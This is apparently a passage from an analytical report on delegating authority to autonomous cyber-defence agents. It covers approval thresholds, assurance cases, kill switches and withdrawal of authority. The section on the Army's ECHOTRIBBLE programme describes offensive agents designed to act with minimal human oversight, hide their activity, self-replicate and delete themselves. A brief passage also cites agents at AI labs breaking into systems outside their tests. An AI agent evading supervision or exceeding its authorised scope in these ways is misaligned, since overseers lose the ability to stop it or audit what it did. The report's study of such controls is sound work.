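|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for an hour | 1 | 0.5 | 24% | 2% |
| Isolate a workstation for ten minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 39% | 4% |
| Shut down the parts server for an hour | 40 | 1 | 86% | 29% |

Suppose one alert makes an intrusion 25% likely and a second makes it 84% likely, as in the earlier example of the parts database.

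In peacetime, one alert is enough for the software to block an address without human approval. The block affects few people and ends after an hour. In a conflict, almost any unusual connection would pass the 2% threshold, so the depot needs a list of addresses that the software must never block, such as the transport unit's.

Whether to let the software isolate a workstation on its own is a closer decision. In peacetime, it should request human approval after one alert and isolate the machine without approval after two. In a conflict, it should isolate the machine without approval after one alert, with a cap on how many machines it can isolate.

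In peacetime, even two alerts fall just short of the threshold for the parts server, so the software should ask before shutting it down. In a conflict, two alerts would be enough under the formula for the software to shut the server down itself. But an hour without the server would break the commander's minimum of 20 parts requests an hour, which the formula doesn't account for because it includes only average losses. The commander should keep that decision and delegate a milder action, such as cutting the server's links to outside networks while clerks keep using it.

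Lower thresholds in wartime also make it easier for an enemy to take workstations offline by triggering false alerts.

### The case for wide authority

Automated attacks can require defensive actions faster than people can approve them. Suppose an attack produces 60 alerts an hour and the depot's only analyst needs three minutes for each. The analyst clears 20 an hour, so after three hours 120 alerts are waiting and the newest will wait six hours.

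The US Army explored this problem in a wargame on 27 April 2026. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon with 14 technology executives. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike among the companies. According to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, the scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. The enemy used AI to launch repeated waves of cyber attacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. The executives recommended responses, and military participants questioned them.

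The main conclusion of the exercise was that defence at human speed may no longer be enough. This is weak evidence, because the scenario assumed an enemy too fast for people and many of the companies involved sell AI or security products. The exercise was more useful for raising policy questions.

Officials have presented a "risk continuum" as a possible policy, under which the amount of human involvement would depend on the situation. Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, suggested that human oversight might remain the default in peacetime, while a wave of attacks in wartime might justify letting agents act more freely. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Pugh acknowledged in August that autonomous responses still raised policy and legal questions.

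The wargame also led to Project Griffin, the Army's effort to buy defensive agents. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* says the system should automatically isolate machines or block traffic when suspicious activity meets set thresholds. Administrators must be able to adjust the confidence thresholds for different responses, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. The Army could use these settings to apply a risk continuum, since a commander could lower the thresholds when a conflict began. The required kill switch would stop pending actions within seconds, but reversing completed actions would require the separate undo function.

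*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. World Wide Technology plans to connect its agents to security tools partly through MCP, the standard that Dotterrer and colleagues identify as a possible weak point.

Staff shortages are another argument for delegation. Lieutenant General Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that creating and training agents was the fastest and easiest way to add to the workforce.

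The argument for letting software act alone is strongest for equipment that is out of contact. A ship keeping radio silence can't ask headquarters for approval, but its crew can decide, even without a cyber specialist aboard. A jammed drone has no crew, so its commander has to choose before launch between software that acts alone and software that leaves an intruder in place until the link returns.

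### The case for narrow authority

A person who approves the wrong action usually harms one machine at a time, while software can repeat a mistake across a network before anyone notices. This matters more in defence than in attack. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that an attacker gets a clear signal when an attack works, but a defender often gets no clear signal of whether an action helped. According to Martin, Chismon concludes that a person must weigh and answer for each defensive action, and that nobody should rely on agentic defence yet.

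The NCSC is nevertheless helping to build Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC expects these agents to find and fix weaknesses without necessarily needing human intervention. The two positions are compatible if Chismon is describing what is safe now and Cyber Shield is a long-term goal. The NCSC acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and it plans a research agenda on the problem. Meanwhile, it recommends low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts.

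According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC's general guidance on AI agents says organisations should first work out how much autonomy an agent needs. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* adds that organisations should be able to trace every action to a particular system or user, and stop an agent quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

Commanders also answer for effects they didn't choose. If software shuts down the parts server and a battalion runs short of parts, the officer who gave the software that authority is still accountable. Officers may reasonably want to make such decisions themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, treats accountability as a separate category of risk, alongside problems such as excessive access rights.

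#### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval protects the depot only if the analyst sometimes refuses. An analyst with 120 requests waiting may approve each one after a glance, especially if the last 50 were correct. If that happens, q in the formula falls towards zero, and approval adds delay but prevents few mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their work.

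The depot can measure this by occasionally adding a request it knows is wrong. If analysts reject 16 of 20 such requests on a quiet day but only 6 of 20 during a busy exercise, the commander knows how well approval catches wrong requests in each case. Staff have to run these checks in drills or block the action after an analyst approves it, so that a mistake does no damage.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. It shows that a person's formal approval may be no safeguard, but it also supports giving software wide authority over small, reversible actions, because analysts may then have time to examine larger ones carefully, such as shutting down a server, before approving them.

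Britain's ARCD programme studied how people and defensive software work together. Frazer-Nash says the researchers built prototypes and evaluated them with military users to explore how different levels of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption, but it gives no results. Trust is an incomplete measure because users may trust software that is wrong. A better test would measure how often users approve correct actions and refuse incorrect ones at each level of autonomy.

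### The Army's agents for cyber work roles

US Army Cyber Command is already widening its agents' authority in steps. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who create agents for jobs such as data engineer and host analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that the group took about 45 days to create agents and train them to copy human workflows. By August the command had 17 agentic and cyber protection "mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day.

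Agents have to pass the command's job qualification process before they get a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*. People check an agent's work before it moves on to its next task and retrain it after mistakes. According to Lawrence, Eubank said in October that in the next stage, the command writes limits based on what human operators have learned, then gradually loosens them. Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed" by then.

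This is a sensible order, but Eubank's statement doesn't include the number of missions or the rate of mistakes, so outsiders can't tell how much it proves. The comparison with human training also has limits. An examiner can assume that a qualified analyst won't rebuild every server because of a strange log entry, so doesn't test for it, but that assumption may be wrong for software. A retrained agent is also effectively a new version and should have to qualify again.

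The pace is much faster than the command once planned. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a roadmap that began with AI-assisted operations and was meant to reach semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

### Offensive agents and ECHOTRIBBLE

Authority is a different problem in offence, because the software acts on someone else's computers. The US government supports both defensive and offensive uses. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the March 2026 cyber strategy, in which the White House promises agentic AI for "network defense and disruption".

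In October 2026, Biddle reported in The Intercept on ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for agents that would move through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets. According to a document for potential contractors, this could mean disabling a target permanently or temporarily, or deleting it. The Army could set triggers in advance to determine what the agents attacked and where, but the agents would otherwise direct themselves. They would also hide their activity, report back as little as possible and remove themselves when finished.

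Public records support much of this account. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a page where the innovation centre that runs the programme with the Army says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Slides from a public event in June describe software that copies itself to other devices. Only the leaked documents state that offensive missions are the main purpose.

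The programme was still at an early stage in October. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and five presented theirs. On 8 October the Army picked one without naming the company, but it had not yet awarded a contract. The June slides had planned a prototype for about 23 November.

#### The critics and the Army's silence

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already attacked unintended targets. He also founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) relays two more objections from Biddle's article. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worried that an enemy might route its operations through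 an American water utility, and that an agent might disable the utility on its way to the target. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US military, said today's public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea.

None of the critics had tested ECHOTRIBBLE, and the known incidents involved other software. But the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents broke into systems outside their tests, are good evidence for the critics' concern about unintended targets.

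Army Cyber Command didn't answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. A week before the article appeared, Eubank had said that the command's limits on agents also drew on lessons about attacking networks, but this was a general statement that didn't mention ECHOTRIBBLE.

The design also conflicts with the safeguards that make autonomous defence more acceptable. Operators can't supervise an agent that rarely reports, and they may not be able to stop one on a network with no outside connection. If the agent deletes itself afterwards, investigators may lose the record of what it did.

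#### Distinction, proportionality and responsibility

In armed conflict, the principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. This applies to every machine an agent attacks on the way to its final target, as well as to the target itself. People planning an operation can check who owns each system, but an agent that finds its own route has to classify each one from the data it finds there. One rented server may hold both a military command system and a hospital's records. Lawyers also disagree about whether an operation that only deletes data or temporarily disables a computer legally counts as an attack.

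Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone therefore has to estimate the harm beforehand, which is difficult if the software copies itself. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russia's military released against Ukraine in 2017, disrupted companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The military advantage can also change, and an agent that seldom communicates may not receive the update that its target has lost its military value or that a ceasefire has begun.

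States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether they use people or software. Individual responsibility is less clear. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a commander's duty to control subordinates applies to human subordinates. If a software agent disables a hospital by mistake, the officer who released it may not have intended anything unlawful. Armed forces can reduce this problem by requiring a named officer to approve the targets, permitted routes, time limit and expected harm before each release. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not require this approval, because it exempts cyber capabilities.

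Outside armed conflict, the rules on distinction and proportionality in attack don't apply. An agent that enters a network in another country may still violate that country's sovereignty, although governments disagree about how far sovereignty limits cyber operations. A defender confined to the depot's own network avoids most of these questions.

### The assurance case

The depot can justify giving a defender authority by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case breaks that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the remaining doubts. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the software is safe in general. Britain has long required similar documents, called safety cases, in hazardous industries such as offshore oil.

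Suppose the depot wants to delegate one action to the software, isolating an office workstation. The claim might be: "Version 2.3 may isolate an office workstation for up to ten minutes without approval, because this will not reduce the supply of parts below 20 requests an hour."

Writing the case would show that one of the limits suggested earlier, a cap of two isolated machines every ten minutes, is too loose for the depot. The depot issues parts from three computers. If each handles a third of the normal 40 requests an hour, isolating two would leave capacity for about 13, well below the commander's minimum. The software should therefore isolate only one of the three at a time, which would leave capacity for about 27.

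The evidence for the revised version, with invented figures, might look like this.

| What has to be true | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software can isolate only office workstations | Network equipment refused all 200 test commands aimed at servers | Someone could change the equipment's settings |
| Isolation alone can't break the minimum | The one-computer limit leaves 27 requests an hour; 300 emulated trials had no failures | If another of the three computers has broken down, supply falls to 13 |
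| False alerts do little harm | In 30 days of silent running, it would have isolated six issuing computers wrongly, delaying about 13 requests | That month had no major exercise |
| Staff can undo a mistake | Clerks reconnected a machine within two minutes in all 20 drills | Nobody has tried this during a real attack |

The doubts can lead to further changes. For example, the software could check that the other two issuing computers are working before it isolates the third, and request approval if they aren't. The commander then signs the case and accepts the remaining risk, which also establishes who is responsible for a mistake.

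Approving this action does not authorise the software to take any others. The depot would need a separate case for letting the software isolate a server, even with the same detector.

#### Expiry after changes

The case should expire after any change that would invalidate a readiness claim, such as a new version of the defender. It should also expire on a fixed date, such as 90 days after signing, because attackers change even when the software doesn't. When the case expires, the software should act only after approval until testers have repeated the relevant trials.

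Frequent updates make this difficult. If 300 trials take a little over three days on ten copies of the network, a defender updated every week would spend almost half its time without authority. The depot can avoid this by keeping the old version in service while it tests the new one. But if the update fixes a serious security flaw, the commander may have to choose between a defender with a known weakness and one that has had less testing.

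If a commander lowers the confidence threshold at the start of a conflict, trials run at the peacetime setting no longer show how the software will behave. The Army would have to test the wartime settings of any risk continuum before a war, against simulated enemies who deliberately trigger false alerts.

#### Monitoring, rollback and withdrawal

After the software goes into service, staff compare its behaviour with the figures in the case. The estimate from silent running was six wrongful isolations a month. If mistakes occur independently and the true rate is still six, the depot would see 12 or more in only about 2% of months, so 12 is a reasonable threshold for suspending the software's authority and investigating. Staff should also watch for unusually few isolations, because the detector may have stopped detecting intruders.

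Rollback can mean reversing an action or returning to an earlier version of the software. The depot needs both, because reconnecting a workstation lets the clerk resume work, but a faulty detector may isolate it again a minute later. An earlier version helps only if its assurance case is still valid and it has no flaw that attackers now know about.

Any operator on duty should be able to withdraw the software's authority, but only the commander should be able to restore it. The method of withdrawal has to work independently of the software, which may be faulty or under an attacker's control. For instance, operators could cancel the software's account on the network equipment. They should then check for machines that are still isolated, since cancelling the account won't necessarily reconnect them.

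Withdrawing the software during an attack sends all the alerts back to the analyst. The depot therefore has to practise working without it, and keep a simple playbook that can still block addresses and isolate workstations when the software is off.
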